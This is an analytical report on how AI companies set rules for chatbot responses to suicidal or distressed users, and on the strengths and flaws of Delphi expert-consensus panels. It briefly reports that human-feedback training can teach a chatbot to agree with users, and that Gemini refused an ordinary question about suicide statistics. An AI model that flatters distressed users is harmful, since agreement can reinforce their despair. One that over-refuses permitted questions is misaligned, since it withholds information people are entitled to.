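# Expert Consensus on How AI Models Should Respond to Mental Distress Across Cultures

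## Why models need written rules for conversations about distress

General-purpose AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer people who are suicidal, psychotic or in despair, although they were not built for that purpose. The companies that make them therefore write rules in advance for how a model should respond, and consult clinicians and sometimes people who have been through such crises. Even a very short message can be difficult to answer, such as "I'm tired. My family would be better off without me."

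The user has not mentioned death. The words could come from an exhausted parent at the end of a bad week or from someone with a plan for suicide tonight, and clinicians have reason to take them seriously. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, cites the interpersonal theory of suicide, according to which a wish to die can arise when people feel both that they burden others and that they do not belong. The message expresses the feeling of being a burden, but two sentences are not enough to tell whether the user also feels cut off from other people. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) classes a nearly identical sentence, "Sometimes I wonder if everyone would be better off without me", as suicidal ideation (thoughts of wanting to die). All five models tested in that study dealt poorly with indirect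 signals of this kind.

A company that wants its model to answer the message well has four decisions to make beforehand:

- Whether the model should ask directly about suicide. In a method called Question, Persuade and Refer, which crisis hotlines use and which members of the public can learn, the helper begins by asking whether the person is thinking of self-harm and has a plan. A company that adopts the question must also decide what the model does when the user answers yes.
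- Whether to give a crisis line. Most of the large AI companies agree on offering one to users in crisis, but this user may not be in crisis, and a phone number in reply to one ambiguous remark can feel like a dismissal. The right number also depends on the country. And some people avoid helplines on purpose, Saltz and Leibowicz note, because they fear an involuntary stay in a psychiatric ward.
- Whether to suggest involving family. Close relationships protect against suicide, which speaks for it. But here the family is the very group the user feels a burden to, and the model has no way of knowing whether home is a safe place.
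- Whether to keep talking. According to Saltz and Leibowicz's summary of company policies in February 2026, Google's Gemini redirected a user to crisis resources, without continuing the conversation, when a filter rated self-harm as highly probable. OpenAI's rule is the opposite: the model should never quit.

OpenAI (2025) published that rule in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. One of its examples of an indirect expression is "Maybe everyone would be better off if I just went away for good", so the rule covers the sample message. The model should acknowledge the feeling, tell the user that they are not alone, encourage further support and, where appropriate, provide crisis resources, ideally for the user's location. In OpenAI's example answer to a user who talks openly about suicide, the chatbot suggests contacting a friend, relative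 or counselor. Neither of the two sections on self-harm and mental health includes an instruction to ask the user directly about suicide. OpenAI left that decision to training and the model's discretion.

### Where an expert's judgment enters

The Model Spec is a behavior specification, a written statement of what a model should and should not do in given situations. A company uses such a document to train and test its models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what the company's models actually do, and written mainly for people to read and dispute. Clinicians can influence the content at this stage. If they advise that giving only a phone number drives people away, someone has to turn that advice into an instruction a model can follow.

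A written rule has no effect until training builds it into the model. A common method is training from human feedback, in which people write good answers to sample messages or compare several answers and mark the better one. The company uses those comparisons to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher on that prediction. OpenAI meant the first draft of its specification, the *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), as guidance for the researchers and data labelers who produce this material. Experts can write ideal answers or rate answers, and OpenAI has used clinicians for both. A known weakness of this method is that raters tend to reward agreeable answers, so the chatbot learns to agree, which would be one of the worst replies to the sample message.

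To find out whether training worked, a company needs a rubric, a scoring guide that lists what earns each mark. A rubric for the sample message might award a mark for acknowledging the user's exhaustion and another for asking about suicide, and deduct one for the promise that everything will be fine. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues use a scale from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), which psychologists, practitioners and academics with lived experience helped to design. Lived experience means knowledge from having had a mental health problem or caring for someone who has. Experts decide both what earns marks and how many. If mentioning the crisis line earns three marks and asking directly about suicide earns one, a chatbot that only mentions the line will score higher than one that only asks, and reversing the weights would reverse that order.

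Having clinicians apply the rubric to every answer is too expensive for almost everyone. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues sent 2,046 messages to five models three times each and had an automated grader, an AI model that scores another model's responses against a rubric, score the 30,690 answers. *SpecEval* (2025) applies the same idea to whole specifications by having one model judge whether another follows its developer's rules. At this stage, experts influence the scores mostly indirectly, through the rubric and spot checks of the grader's work. For the related task of sorting messages into types of crisis, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues had four domain experts label 206 messages and then chose the model that agreed with them best. The grader repeats any misjudgment in the rubric on every answer, so the error does not average out over thousands of answers.

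### Why distress is hard to write rules for

According to OpenAI, even a capable model needs more than an instruction such as "be helpful and safe", because intelligence can often replace detailed rules where success is objective, as in mathematics, but does not settle which trade-offs to make between values. Nobody can check an answer to the sample message the way a computer can check a proof, but companies can measure how closely the answer matches their own guide. In October 2025, OpenAI's automated tests rated 91% of a new model's answers as compliant in a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. That figure measures compliance with the company's written guidance, and users might have fared better or worse under different guidance.

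It is hard to judge a model's answers by how users fared afterward, because the outcome that matters most, suicide, is rare and may come long after the conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. At that rate, if one way of answering reduced deaths by a tenth compared with another, a trial would need around 40,000 high-risk people in each group, followed for two years, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. By then the company would have replaced the model several times. Some outcomes are easier to measure, such as whether a person contacted a helpline. But even for chatbots designed for mental health, *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka,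 Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 studies, found little systematic monitoring of adverse events. It also found documented cases in which a chatbot missed suicidal thoughts.

The model also has very little information about the person. Earlier suicide attempts and self-injury are the strongest predictors of a later suicide, and most AI systems have no access to that history. A clinician who heard the sample sentence from a patient would know about last year's hospital stay, or would see that the patient was laughing. Some context is available in the text itself, as in the Model Spec's example of a user who has lost a job, cannot pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes, kept for a limited time, that carry warning signs from one conversation into the next. These notes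 cover only what a user has already typed, so there are none for someone who opens a chatbot for the first time and writes the sample message.

With so little information the model will make mistakes, and it can cause harm by doing either too much or too little. The harm from doing too little is publicly documented. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but hid them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), which covers her death and others, reports that ChatGPT did not encourage her to kill herself but did not alert anyone either, as a human therapist would have had to do. The parents of a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself have sued OpenAI, alleging that it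 is responsible for his death.

Doing too much also harms people, though it gets less news coverage. When a helpline sends the police to someone's door, the visit can be dangerous, especially for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence. A chatbot that ends the conversation and displays a phone number may leave a person alone when they most need help. Excessive caution also blocks ordinary questions. In one comparison that Saltz and Leibowicz describe, Gemini would not give the number of people in the United States who die by suicide each year. Overreaction can also lead to too little help, because fear of forced hospitalization is one reason people hide suicidal thoughts. If ChatGPT had been known for alerting the authorities, Rottenberg might have received help or might have told the chatbot nothing, and the public facts of the case don't show which would have happened.

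### How common these conversations are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts these shares into 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

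OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, that its estimates may change materially, and that the categories overlap, since one person can show signs of more than one problem. The company also accepts some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases. Because real cases are so rare, false alarms can outnumber them. A detector might catch 99% of the users with explicit signs and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, 150 have such signs, so the detector would find about 149 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. About seven in eight of its alarms would be false. This matters for the four decisions because a rule that triggers a drastic step on every alarm would mostly affect people who were never in danger.

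The 0.15% could equally be an undercount, because it covers only *explicit* signs of planning or intent. The sample message contains none, so it could be counted only in a separate estimate, that 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. Neither estimate includes people who conceal their thoughts.

When the figures came out, the technology newsletter Platformer hoped for updated data within six months to a year. OpenAI's mental health updates of February and May 2026 gave no new rates, but OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported a larger user base of more than 900 million people a week. At the old rates, that would mean about 1.35 million people with explicit suicidal signs and 630,000 with possible psychosis or mania. These are rough projections at best, because the company has since retrained its models and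 refined its detection.

*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a newer survey in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. The figures include everyone who said they sought help, most of whom were presumably in no danger, so they cannot be used to update OpenAI's percentages. They do suggest that the specification for distress applies to much of what people use these products for, well beyond emergencies.

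### Three questions behind the word "consensus"

No test can certify that a model's answer is right, so companies rely on expert agreement. But experts who agree on a rule may understand it differently.

Experts may agree about what works. Research can answer factual questions such as whether asking someone directly about suicide helps them, or whether a personal introduction to a therapist leads to treatment more often than a written referral. Saltz and Leibowicz cite evidence in favor of the personal introduction for adolescents with depression and anxiety. However, such evidence comes largely from human helpers, and whether it applies to chatbots is a separate factual question.

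Experts who agree about what matters and what a policy would do may still disagree about whether to adopt it. Suppose they all expected that if a chatbot alerted relatives whenever it saw a message like the sample, some people would survive who would otherwise have died, and many more would lose their privacy, a few of them to relatives who mistreat them. A psychiatrist who has lost patients may weigh those outcomes differently from a former patient who remembers being taken away in handcuffs, even if both have read the same studies. OpenAI made a choice of this kind when it decided not to refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy.

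Experts may also agree about what an AI should be allowed to do. One person Saltz and Leibowicz consulted suggested treating chatbots as the equivalent of trained laypeople, who ask questions and direct others to care. Others ask why a human needs a license to practice therapy when a chatbot does not. Companies already set such limits. For users aged 13 to 17, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a December 2025 rule that the model should encourage the involvement of parents or other trusted adults when there is a credible risk. In February 2026, the company announced that adult users would be able to name a contact in advance who would be notified if the user seemed to need support. This approach lets adults decide whether to involve family, and it is based as much on a view of the chatbot's proper role as on any finding about suicide.

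A single rating does not distinguish between these kinds of judgment. A psychiatrist might give a low score to the statement "the model should ask the user directly about suicide" for different reasons. She may doubt that the question helps. She may think it helps but that a stranger's privacy matters more. Or she may ask her own patients every day and object only to a machine asking. A good trial could change her score in the first case, but probably not in the other two, and a company that sees only the score cannot tell which reason she had.

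## What consensus means in a Delphi process

A company can ask one psychiatrist what she meant by a score, but it needs a procedure to get the judgment of forty clinicians. A common one in medicine is the Delphi process, which surveys a chosen panel and lets members revise their answers after seeing the group's results. Khodyakov (2023) lists four defining features: anonymity, repeated rounds, feedback to the participants and a statistical group result.

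Suppose a panel rates the item "The model should ask the user directly about suicide". Members don't see who gave which rating, so a second-year nurse can disagree with a professor without either of them finding out. The organizers usually do know, since they have to send everyone the next questionnaire. In the second round, members see the item again with feedback, such as the group's median rating, the spread around it and a selection of comments. This is called controlled feedback because the organizers decide what goes into it. Members then keep their rating or change it. After the last round, the organizers usually calculate the item's endorsement rate, which is the share of members who rated it essential or important. If the result reaches the consensus threshold, often 70% or 80%, they adopt the item.

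Consensus has a narrower meaning in a Delphi process than in everyday use. If the threshold is 70% agreement, a panel of 40 can reach consensus that the model should ask about suicide even though 12 members think it should not. The process doesn't require anyone to persuade those 12 or find out why they object.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, developed Delphi around 1950 for military forecasting. An earlier RAND project had combined the published forecasts of horse-racing handicappers, which could be checked against the race results within a day. Military planners had no such check. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) gives the method's aim as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts", which is more modest than finding the right answer.

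Early panels mostly estimated quantities and dates. Helmer-Hirschberg explained in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967) that a panel filled in four questionnaires, and the organizers asked only members whose estimates fell outside the interquartile range (the middle half of the answers) to defend or reconsider them. Dalkey reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) that the spread of answers was usually wide in the first round and shrank with each further one. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023), RAND's current advice, describes the resulting consensus as "a form of evidence" for decisions that people must make with incomplete information. Setting rules for how a chatbot answers suicidal users is one such decision.

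### Other ways to ask a group

In an open meeting, everyone knows who is speaking, and the most senior or talkative members can set the direction. The chair often summarizes the discussion instead of counting votes. The nominal group technique also uses a meeting, but members write down their ideas in silence, read them out in turn, discuss them and then vote in private. *Structuring Digital Mental Health Care Navigation* (2026) is a recent example of the technique in digital mental health.

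The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method adapts Delphi by adding a meeting. A small panel, typically of nine clinicians, reads a review of the research and privately rates a long list of specific patient scenarios from 1 to 9. The members then meet, discuss where their ratings differed, and rate again. They don't have to agree, because the method classes scenarios that split the panel as "uncertain". It might suit chatbots better than Delphi does, since panelists could rate particular cases, such as the message "I'm tired. My family would be better off without me", whereas Delphi items tend to be general statements.

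The cheapest alternative to a Delphi process is a single survey. Panel members answer independently, but they can't learn from colleagues or correct a rating based on a misread question.

Despite Delphi's popularity, it is not clear that anonymous rounds do better than a good meeting. Sackman (1974) drew on about 150 Delphi studies for *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, and found very few direct comparisons. In one, anonymous groups estimated facts from an almanac slightly more accurately than groups that met, but the difference could have been due to chance. In another, people estimated the effort for a software project substantially better face to face. A third favored Delphi for economic forecasts, but the comparison groups had no leader and had to spend a fixed time on each forecast, which is not how a competent committee works. None of the three involved clinicians,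 and all are more than fifty years old.

### A panel on what chatbots should watch for

Few Delphi studies deal with chatbots and mental distress. One of them, *Identifying critical areas for safer mental health chatbot interactions* (Bolpagni, Fietta and colleagues, 2026), examines which kinds of distress a mental health chatbot must detect and the minimum it should do about each. Of the 336 experts invited in October 2024, 52 joined and 39 finished both rounds. About 94% were in Italy, and nearly 90% were clinical psychologists.

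Two psychologists drew up the starting list from published triage scales, which clinicians use to sort patients by urgency, and from research on detecting mental illness in text. Judging by the panel's later changes, the list's 14 areas must have been suicidal ideation and attempts, self-harm, psychosis, mania, depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, eating disorders, substance addiction, pathological gambling, sleep disorders, bullying and harassment, isolation, and antisocial behavior.

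In the first round, members rated the relevance of each area from 1 to 5, ranked the areas by clinical severity, and commented on wording and gaps. They preferred symptoms to diagnoses because they thought a chatbot could detect signs of distress in what people write but should not try to diagnose them. They therefore changed "Depressive disorders" to "Depressive symptoms". They removed sleep disorders and split three areas in two, separating suicidal ideation from suicidal intention and attempts, bullying from harassment and abuse, and psychotic symptoms from hallucinations and delusions. They also proposed five new areas: pathological grief, burnout and harassment at work, issues of sexuality and gender identity, crimes against property and institutions, and obsessive-compulsive symptoms. These changes brought the total to 21 areas.

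Before the second round, members saw the group's scores and a summary of the comments. They then rated and ranked everything again. For each area, they also chose the minimum necessary response from six levels, ranging from empathetic listening to emergency contact information.

An area passed if at least 70% of the 39 members (28 people) rated it 4 or 5 and the interquartile range was below 2. The interquartile test adds little protection against a divided panel because it rarely has any effect. If at least three quarters of members rate an area 4 or 5, the middle half of the ratings must lie between 4 and 5, so the range is at most 1. The test can therefore exclude only areas with between 70% and 75% support. Seven areas failed and 14 remained.

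To put them in order, Bolpagni and colleagues used a Borda count, in which each place in a member's ranking is worth one point less than the place above it and the area with the most points comes first. They then measured how far the members' rankings agreed with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W. If *m* members rank *n* areas, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each area's rank total and the average rank total, then

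W = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)).

W is 1 if all members submit the same ranking and 0 if all areas end up with the same rank total, as they roughly would if members ranked at random. The panel's W was 0.78. With 39 members, this means the average correlation between two members' rankings is about 0.77, which is high.

| Rank | Area | Minimum response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suicidal ideation | Emergency contact information |
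| 2 | Suicidal intention and attempts | Emergency contact information |
| 3 | Psychotic symptoms | Suggest a mental health professional |
| 4 | Antisocial behavior toward people | Suggest a mental health professional |
| 5 | Isolation and lack of social support | Empathetic listening |
| 6 | Self-harm | Suggest a mental health professional |
| 7 | Eating disorders | Suggest a mental health professional |
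| 8 | Bullying | Suggest a mental health professional |
| 9 | Depressive symptoms | Suggest a mental health professional |
| 10 | Anxious symptoms | Self-help techniques |
| 11 | Harassment and physical, sexual and psychological abuse | Emergency contact information |
| 12 | Substance addiction | Suggest a mental health professional |
| 13 | Post-traumatic stress symptoms | Suggest a mental health professional |
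| 14 | Behavioral addictions | Suggest a mental health professional |

The response in the last column is the one that most members chose for that area, which need not have been a majority.

The sample message would probably count as suicidal ideation, so under this framework the chatbot would have to provide emergency contacts immediately. Bolpagni and colleagues add that it must not try to manage the risk on its own. This is close to the redirection Saltz and Leibowicz described for Gemini. OpenAI's rule that the model should never quit is compatible with the table, which sets only a minimum, but is in tension with the ban on managing the risk alone. Nobody asked the panel whether the chatbot should first find out what the user meant.

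### Results that do not fit together

The study seems to contradict itself on psychosis. According to the results section, the panel excluded "Psychotic symptoms (hallucinations and delusions)" because recognizing them takes clinical observation that a chatbot can't provide. Yet psychotic symptoms rank third in the table, and the discussion counts them among the highest priorities. Depending on which part they followed, a developer would build a chatbot that either ignores psychosis or treats it as nearly the most serious thing a user can reveal.

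The second round began with 21 areas and removed seven, leaving 14. The final table omits all five new areas and mania, so only one psychosis item can have been removed. The first round had created two such items, "Psychotic symptoms" and "Sensory alterations (hallucinations and delusions)", and the text's name for the excluded item seems to combine them. Most likely the panel dropped the sensory alterations and kept the psychotic symptoms.

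Hallucinations and delusions are the central symptoms of psychosis. If a chatbot can't recognize them in text, there is little left for it to detect under "psychotic symptoms" apart from disorganized speech. Whether software can recognize them is a technical question, and a panel of clinical psychologists with no computer scientists was poorly placed to answer it. OpenAI evidently thought at least some detection was possible, since the estimates it published a year later covered psychosis and mania.

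The order of the first two rows is also odd. The panel was told to rank by severity, and clinical scales treat a plan or an intention to die as more severe than thoughts of dying, but the panel put ideation first. Bolpagni and colleagues explain that, for prevention, the time to intervene is when someone has the thought, before it turns into a plan. That is a good reason to want a chatbot to detect ideation, but it also suggests that some members ranked the areas by how useful it would be to detect them rather than by severity. This makes little practical difference here because both areas get the same response.

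The ranking of abuse is harder to explain. Abuse comes 11th, three places below bullying, even though it gets the highest level of response and the panel had separated it from bullying because it can involve immediate physical danger. Isolation ranks fifth, above self-harm, but gets the lowest level of response. Bolpagni and colleagues note that priority and intensity of response do not always go together, and they discuss isolation but not the rank of abuse. Abuse may rank low because the item is broad, covering everything from harassment to sexual violence. A panel member thinking of a typical case might rank it low and still want an emergency number on the screen in case of the worst.

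A company can't treat the ranks as a measure of urgency. If it weighted the marks in its rubric by rank, a model would lose more marks for overlooking a lonely user than for overlooking one whose partner beats her. If it weighted them by response level, the model would lose more for overlooking the abused user. The company could say that either rubric was based on the same expert consensus, and the high W would not help it choose between them, because W shows only that the members gave similar rankings.

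### What the comments add to the scores

An earlier study from the same group shows more clearly what members mean by their ratings, because it includes scores for every item and sample comments on many. *Development of a Comprehensive Evaluation Scale for LLM-Powered Counseling Chatbots* (Bolpagni and Gabrielli, 2025) used a two-round Delphi with 16 experts to build a questionnaire for users to rate a counseling chatbot. The final version has 27 items on topics such as trust, emotional support and memory.

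In the first round, 75% of the experts agreed that the item "The chatbot encourages me to take positive steps towards my goals" was relevant. One expert commented that a person with an eating disorder might have the goal of losing an extreme amount of weight. A chatbot that encouraged this goal would score full marks on the item, a problem that the agreement percentage didn't show. Because of this comment, the researchers removed the mention of goals and kept the positive steps.

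In the second round, one expert wanted to drop the item "The chatbot makes me feel heard and understood", arguing that it measures how well the software tricks people into believing that someone is listening. Thirteen of the 15 remaining experts still rated the item relevant, so it comfortably passed the relevance test. But the objection is about whether a chatbot should produce that feeling at all, and more relevance ratings would not answer that.

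Two experts also admitted that they had given low scores to items they considered relevant, to show which ones they found *most* relevant. Their 3 may have meant the same as a colleague's 4. Near a cutoff, one expert's way of using the scale could decide whether an item is kept. The item "The chatbot often provides incomplete information" was dropped in the second round with 73% support, which would have met the later study's 70% threshold.

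### From agreement to correctness

A company that adopts a panel's rule usually wants more than proof that experts agreed. It wants the agreement to be a reason to think that the rule is right. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Each member is more likely to be right than wrong about the question.
2. The members make their errors independently of one another.
3. There is a fact for them to be right or wrong about.

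If all three hold, a majority can be much more reliable than its individual members, as the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet showed for juries in the 18th century. If each of 39 members has a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, a simple majority will be right about 90% of the time. If 28 say yes and 11 say no, just enough to pass a 70% threshold, the odds that yes is correct are (0.6/0.4)¹⁷, or nearly 1,000 to 1, for someone who first thought yes and no equally likely. But if each member has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be wrong about 90% of the time, and a larger panel would do worse.

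The best-known defender of Delphi in mental health research is Anthony Jorm, an Australian psychologist who co-founded Mental Health First Aid, a program that trains members of the public to help people in a crisis. In a 2015 article on Delphi, he argued that it suits questions that other research can't easily answer. He appealed to the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that a varied group of independent judges can be more accurate than most of its members. *Offering mental health first aid to a person experiencing psychosis* (Cottrill, Bond and colleagues, 2021), which Jorm co-authored, bases its Delphi on the same idea. But forty years before Jorm's article, Sackman had concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and unvalidated, and that institutions should stop using it until someone had shown that it worked.

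**Are the members likely to be right?** Sackman collected studies in which experts and laypeople forecast or evaluated social and technological developments. In most of them, the two groups gave similar answers or were equally accurate. He also recalled a RAND panel that forecast the 1952 presidential election. After four rounds, its seven members converged on Adlai Stevenson, who lost to Dwight Eisenhower.

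A Delphi panel can have relevant experience on one item and be guessing on another. Sackman's examples don't show that psychiatrists know no more about suicide than laypeople, because they are mostly forecasts, which nobody had much practice making. Clinicians regularly ask patients about suicide and see how they react. But hardly any have followed up people who were asked by a chatbot, so on whether the question helps in that setting, a panel in 2024 was closer to Sackman's forecasters than to a ward team.

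Organizers can let panel members abstain from questions outside their expertise. *Developing an appropriate depression and anxiety screening tool* (Meldrum, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) describes a planned Delphi for the Torres Strait region of Australia in which members could answer "outside my expertise" and organizers would exclude those answers from the calculation. With this option, Bolpagni's psychologists could have abstained on whether software can detect delusions.

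Panel members also need time to think. Sackman timed himself as a panelist on a 207-item questionnaire meant to take no more than an hour. He needed 65 minutes, or 19 seconds per item, and told the director that he had no confidence in his answers. The psychosis panel of Cottrill and colleagues had 515 statements to consider over three rounds.

Panelists in a Delphi process answer independently only in the first round, before they have seen anyone else's answers. Sackman argued that the agreement in later rounds is largely conformity. He compared it to an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who showed people a fixed point of light in a dark room. The light seems to move, and people who hear one another's estimates of the movement soon settle on a common figure, even though the light is still.

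An older study that Sackman reprinted is closer to a Delphi questionnaire. In the 1930s Douglas McGregor asked 246 people to predict the membership of the American Communist Party. Without any information, the middle half of their answers ran from 100,000 to 1 million. He later gave them membership figures for previous years that he had multiplied by five, and the middle half narrowed to between 160,000 and 180,000. Another group, which had the true figures, answered between 33,000 and 38,000. If consensus were judged only by the spread of answers, the misled group would count as having reached it, even though its answers were based on false figures.

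Members of a Delphi panel may change their minds for good reasons, such as learning something from another expert's comment about eating disorders. Sackman defined authentic consensus as agreement that people reach by informing and challenging each other, and he thought that feedback consisting of medians gave them little chance to do so. RAND's own experiments, which Dalkey (1969) reported in *The Delphi Method*, support his suspicion. By Sackman's account, members converged just as much when they saw only the group's medians as when they also saw other members' reasons. If they had changed their answers mainly because of those reasons, they should have converged less without them.

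How much conformity distorts the results depends on the study design. Cottrill and colleagues adopted a statement for their guidelines if at least 80% of each panel endorsed it in the first round, and rejected it if endorsement fell below 70% in either panel. Members re-rated only the remaining statements. Feedback therefore had no influence on the ratings behind statements adopted in the first round, and Sackman's objection applies only to those adopted later. Bolpagni and colleagues, by contrast, had members re-rate and re-rank the whole list after seeing the group's scores. Their W of 0.78 comes from the second round, so it reflects both what members thought and how far they adjusted to the first-round order. A first-round W would help to separate the two, but the results section includes only the second-round value.

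Anonymity doesn't remove the errors that members bring with them. People who trained at similar universities, read the same textbooks and work in the same health system tend to be wrong about the same things. If the errors of any two members correlate at only 0.2, the average rating of 39 people is about as accurate as that of 4.5 independent people (39/(1 + 38 × 0.2)). Recruiting more colleagues of the same kind hardly helps, because at that correlation the average of even an unlimited number of members would be no more accurate than that of five independent people. Nobody knows the true correlation for the Italian panel, but its 39 members can't count as 39 separate pieces of evidence.

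Dropout can produce agreement without anyone changing their mind. For example, if 33 of 52 members support an item in the first round, it fails with 63% support. If 13 people then leave before the second round, ten of them opponents tired of being outvoted, the item passes with the support of 30 of the remaining 39, or 77%. The panel in the study by Bolpagni and colleagues did shrink from 52 to 39, and they concede that the loss may have favored the most committed members and pushed the result toward referral to humans. The panel's mix of ages, professions and countries stayed much the same, but this is reassuring only if those who left held the same opinions as similar members who stayed. In the study by Cottrill and colleagues, 85 people began and 59 finished. A simple check would be to compare the first-round ratings of members who left with those of members who stayed.

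Reporting standards are meant to help readers spot such problems. *Recommendations for the Conducting and REporting of Delphi Studies (CREDES)*, a widely used checklist, recommends that researchers justify the choice of Delphi, explain how they selected the experts, describe the procedure and have an outside body review the resulting guidance before publication. Jorm now leads the University of Melbourne project *Improving consensus processes in health sciences* to develop criteria for judging the quality of a consensus process.

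Delphi studies should also report the items that failed to reach consensus. In *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment*, a three-round Delphi on how to assess the safety of digital mental health products in the United Kingdom, 20 experts reached consensus on 41 of 64 items, so a regulator can see that they remained divided on more than a third of the proposals. In the Torres Strait protocol of Meldrum and colleagues, the steering committee decides anything still unresolved after the third round. That is a sensible way to finish a project, but readers need to know which decisions came from the panel and which from the committee.

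Only some of the questions put to a Delphi panel have a correct answer. Whether asking about suicide helps is clearly one of them. Jorm's list of uses for Delphi in mental health research, which Meldrum and colleagues cite, includes estimates and predictions, which can turn out to be wrong, but also determining collective values and defining basic concepts. If a panel agrees to define "relapse" as two weeks of symptoms, there is no true definition that it could have missed. CREDES refers to Delphi's "constructivist nature", meaning that a panel partly creates its result instead of discovering it.

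Single items in the Italian study mix factual questions with value judgments. The minimum necessary response to suicidal ideation depends partly on a factual question, what happens to people who receive a phone number. It also depends on how many users one is willing to alienate to reach one who is in danger, and the panel members' clinical training gives them no special authority on that. Condorcet's calculation applies only to the factual part, and the rating does not show how large that part was.

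Jorm's defense of Delphi is strongest when the method is compared with what would happen without it. Sackman wanted institutions to replace Delphi with rigorously tested questionnaires and experiments, which makes sense for forecasts that events will confirm or refute. But a trial of how chatbots should answer suicidal users would need tens of thousands of people at high risk, and companies have to write their rules now. The alternative to a Delphi panel is often a few employees and the clinicians they happen to know, who can conform to one another just as easily and leave no record of who disagreed. Because Bolpagni and colleagues published their counts, readers can notice the missing psychosis item.

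How much a company should rely on a panel's agreement therefore depends on the item. The company has good reason to trust high first-round agreement on a factual question that clinicians face in their daily work, especially if the panel members trained in different places. For an item about values, 80% agreement shows what most of that panel wanted, and whether users should be bound by it depends on who was on the panel.

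## Who counts as an expert

Clinical psychologists made up nearly 90% of the Italian panel that ranked what a mental health chatbot should detect. Crisis-line volunteers, people who have survived a suicide attempt, or parish priests would probably have produced a different ranking, because each group sees a different part of what happens to someone in despair.

### What each group is in a position to know

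Clinicians have followed many patients over months or years, so they can say which signs tended to come before a suicide attempt, whether an odd remark sounds like psychosis, and what a local hospital does with a referral. They know less about people who never reach them. Only about a third of the young Australians who died by suicide between 2006 and 2015 were in mental health treatment at the time, according to data cited in *Best practice for integrating digital interventions into clinical care* (Bailey et al., 2024). Patients also hide things from clinicians. Sophie Rottenberg, for example, had a therapist who didn't know what she was typing into ChatGPT.

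Researchers compare outcomes across large groups, so they can correct impressions that clinicians form from a few memorable patients. But they can only compare outcomes that somebody chose to measure. *When psychiatry does not learn* (Jackman, 2026) argues that psychiatry's authority influences which harms get measured and whose testimony people believe. If no trial has reported that users feel dismissed when an AI model gives them a crisis number, the reason may be that researchers didn't ask them.

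Crisis-line workers are in nearly the same position as a chatbot because they talk to strangers whose history they don't have, often by text. They know how people tend to react in the first few minutes after a direct question about suicide, but they rarely learn what happened the following week. They also hear only from people willing to contact a helpline, which leaves out anyone who stays away for fear of being forced into hospital.

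People with lived experience can explain why someone would type "My family would be better off without me" instead of "I want to die", and which reply would have made them end the conversation. A clinician can only infer this. But a person who survived a crisis can't speak for those who died, and survivors disagree. *Developing Language and Image Use Guidance for Communicating About Suicide* (Paton, Peprah and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with lived experience expressed some contradictory views when they were brought together to plan an Australian project.

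The label "lived experience" covers people who know different things. *Active involvement of people with lived experience of suicide in suicide research* (Krysinska et al., 2023) counts anyone who has had suicidal thoughts, survived an attempt, cared for someone through a suicidal crisis or lost someone to suicide. A mother who cared for her son through a crisis knows what he was like between appointments and what happened when the police came, but not what he was thinking. She and her son might vote differently on whether a chatbot should suggest involving family, and a single lived-experience panel would hide that disagreement.

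Traditional healers, clergy and elders may know how people in their community talk about wanting to die, whom they confide in and what a family would find shameful. Their standing also gives them some authority to accept or refuse a rule on the community's behalf, but it doesn't mean they know whether the rule works. That authority also has limits, since a gay teenager hiding his sexuality from his pastor would not want the pastor to decide whom a chatbot tells.

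I can't be sure of a community's view from a panel that hardly includes it, and neither can a company.

In the study by Paton and colleagues, two of the 40 experts were Aboriginal and none were Torres Strait Islanders. The panel did not reach consensus on the statements about language specific to those peoples. The researchers suspect that the other members felt unable to judge these statements. If so, the result is weak evidence of whether the advice was good. An option to answer "outside my expertise", like the one in the Torres Strait protocol, would have distinguished members who felt unable to judge from those who disagreed.

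Many people belong to more than one group. On one of the panels that Krysinska and colleagues recruited, 14 of the 29 suicide researchers said they also had lived experience of suicide. A panel's name therefore describes its members' role in the study, but only some of what they know.

### When professionals and young people disagree

Bailey and colleagues asked two panels how clinicians should use digital tools with young people at risk of suicide. One panel had 20 professionals (academics, clinicians and managers of mental health services), and the other had 29 people aged 15 to 25 who had used technology for support with suicidal thoughts or behavior. An item entered the guidelines only if at least 80% of *each* panel rated it essential or important, and 188 of the 326 items met that threshold.

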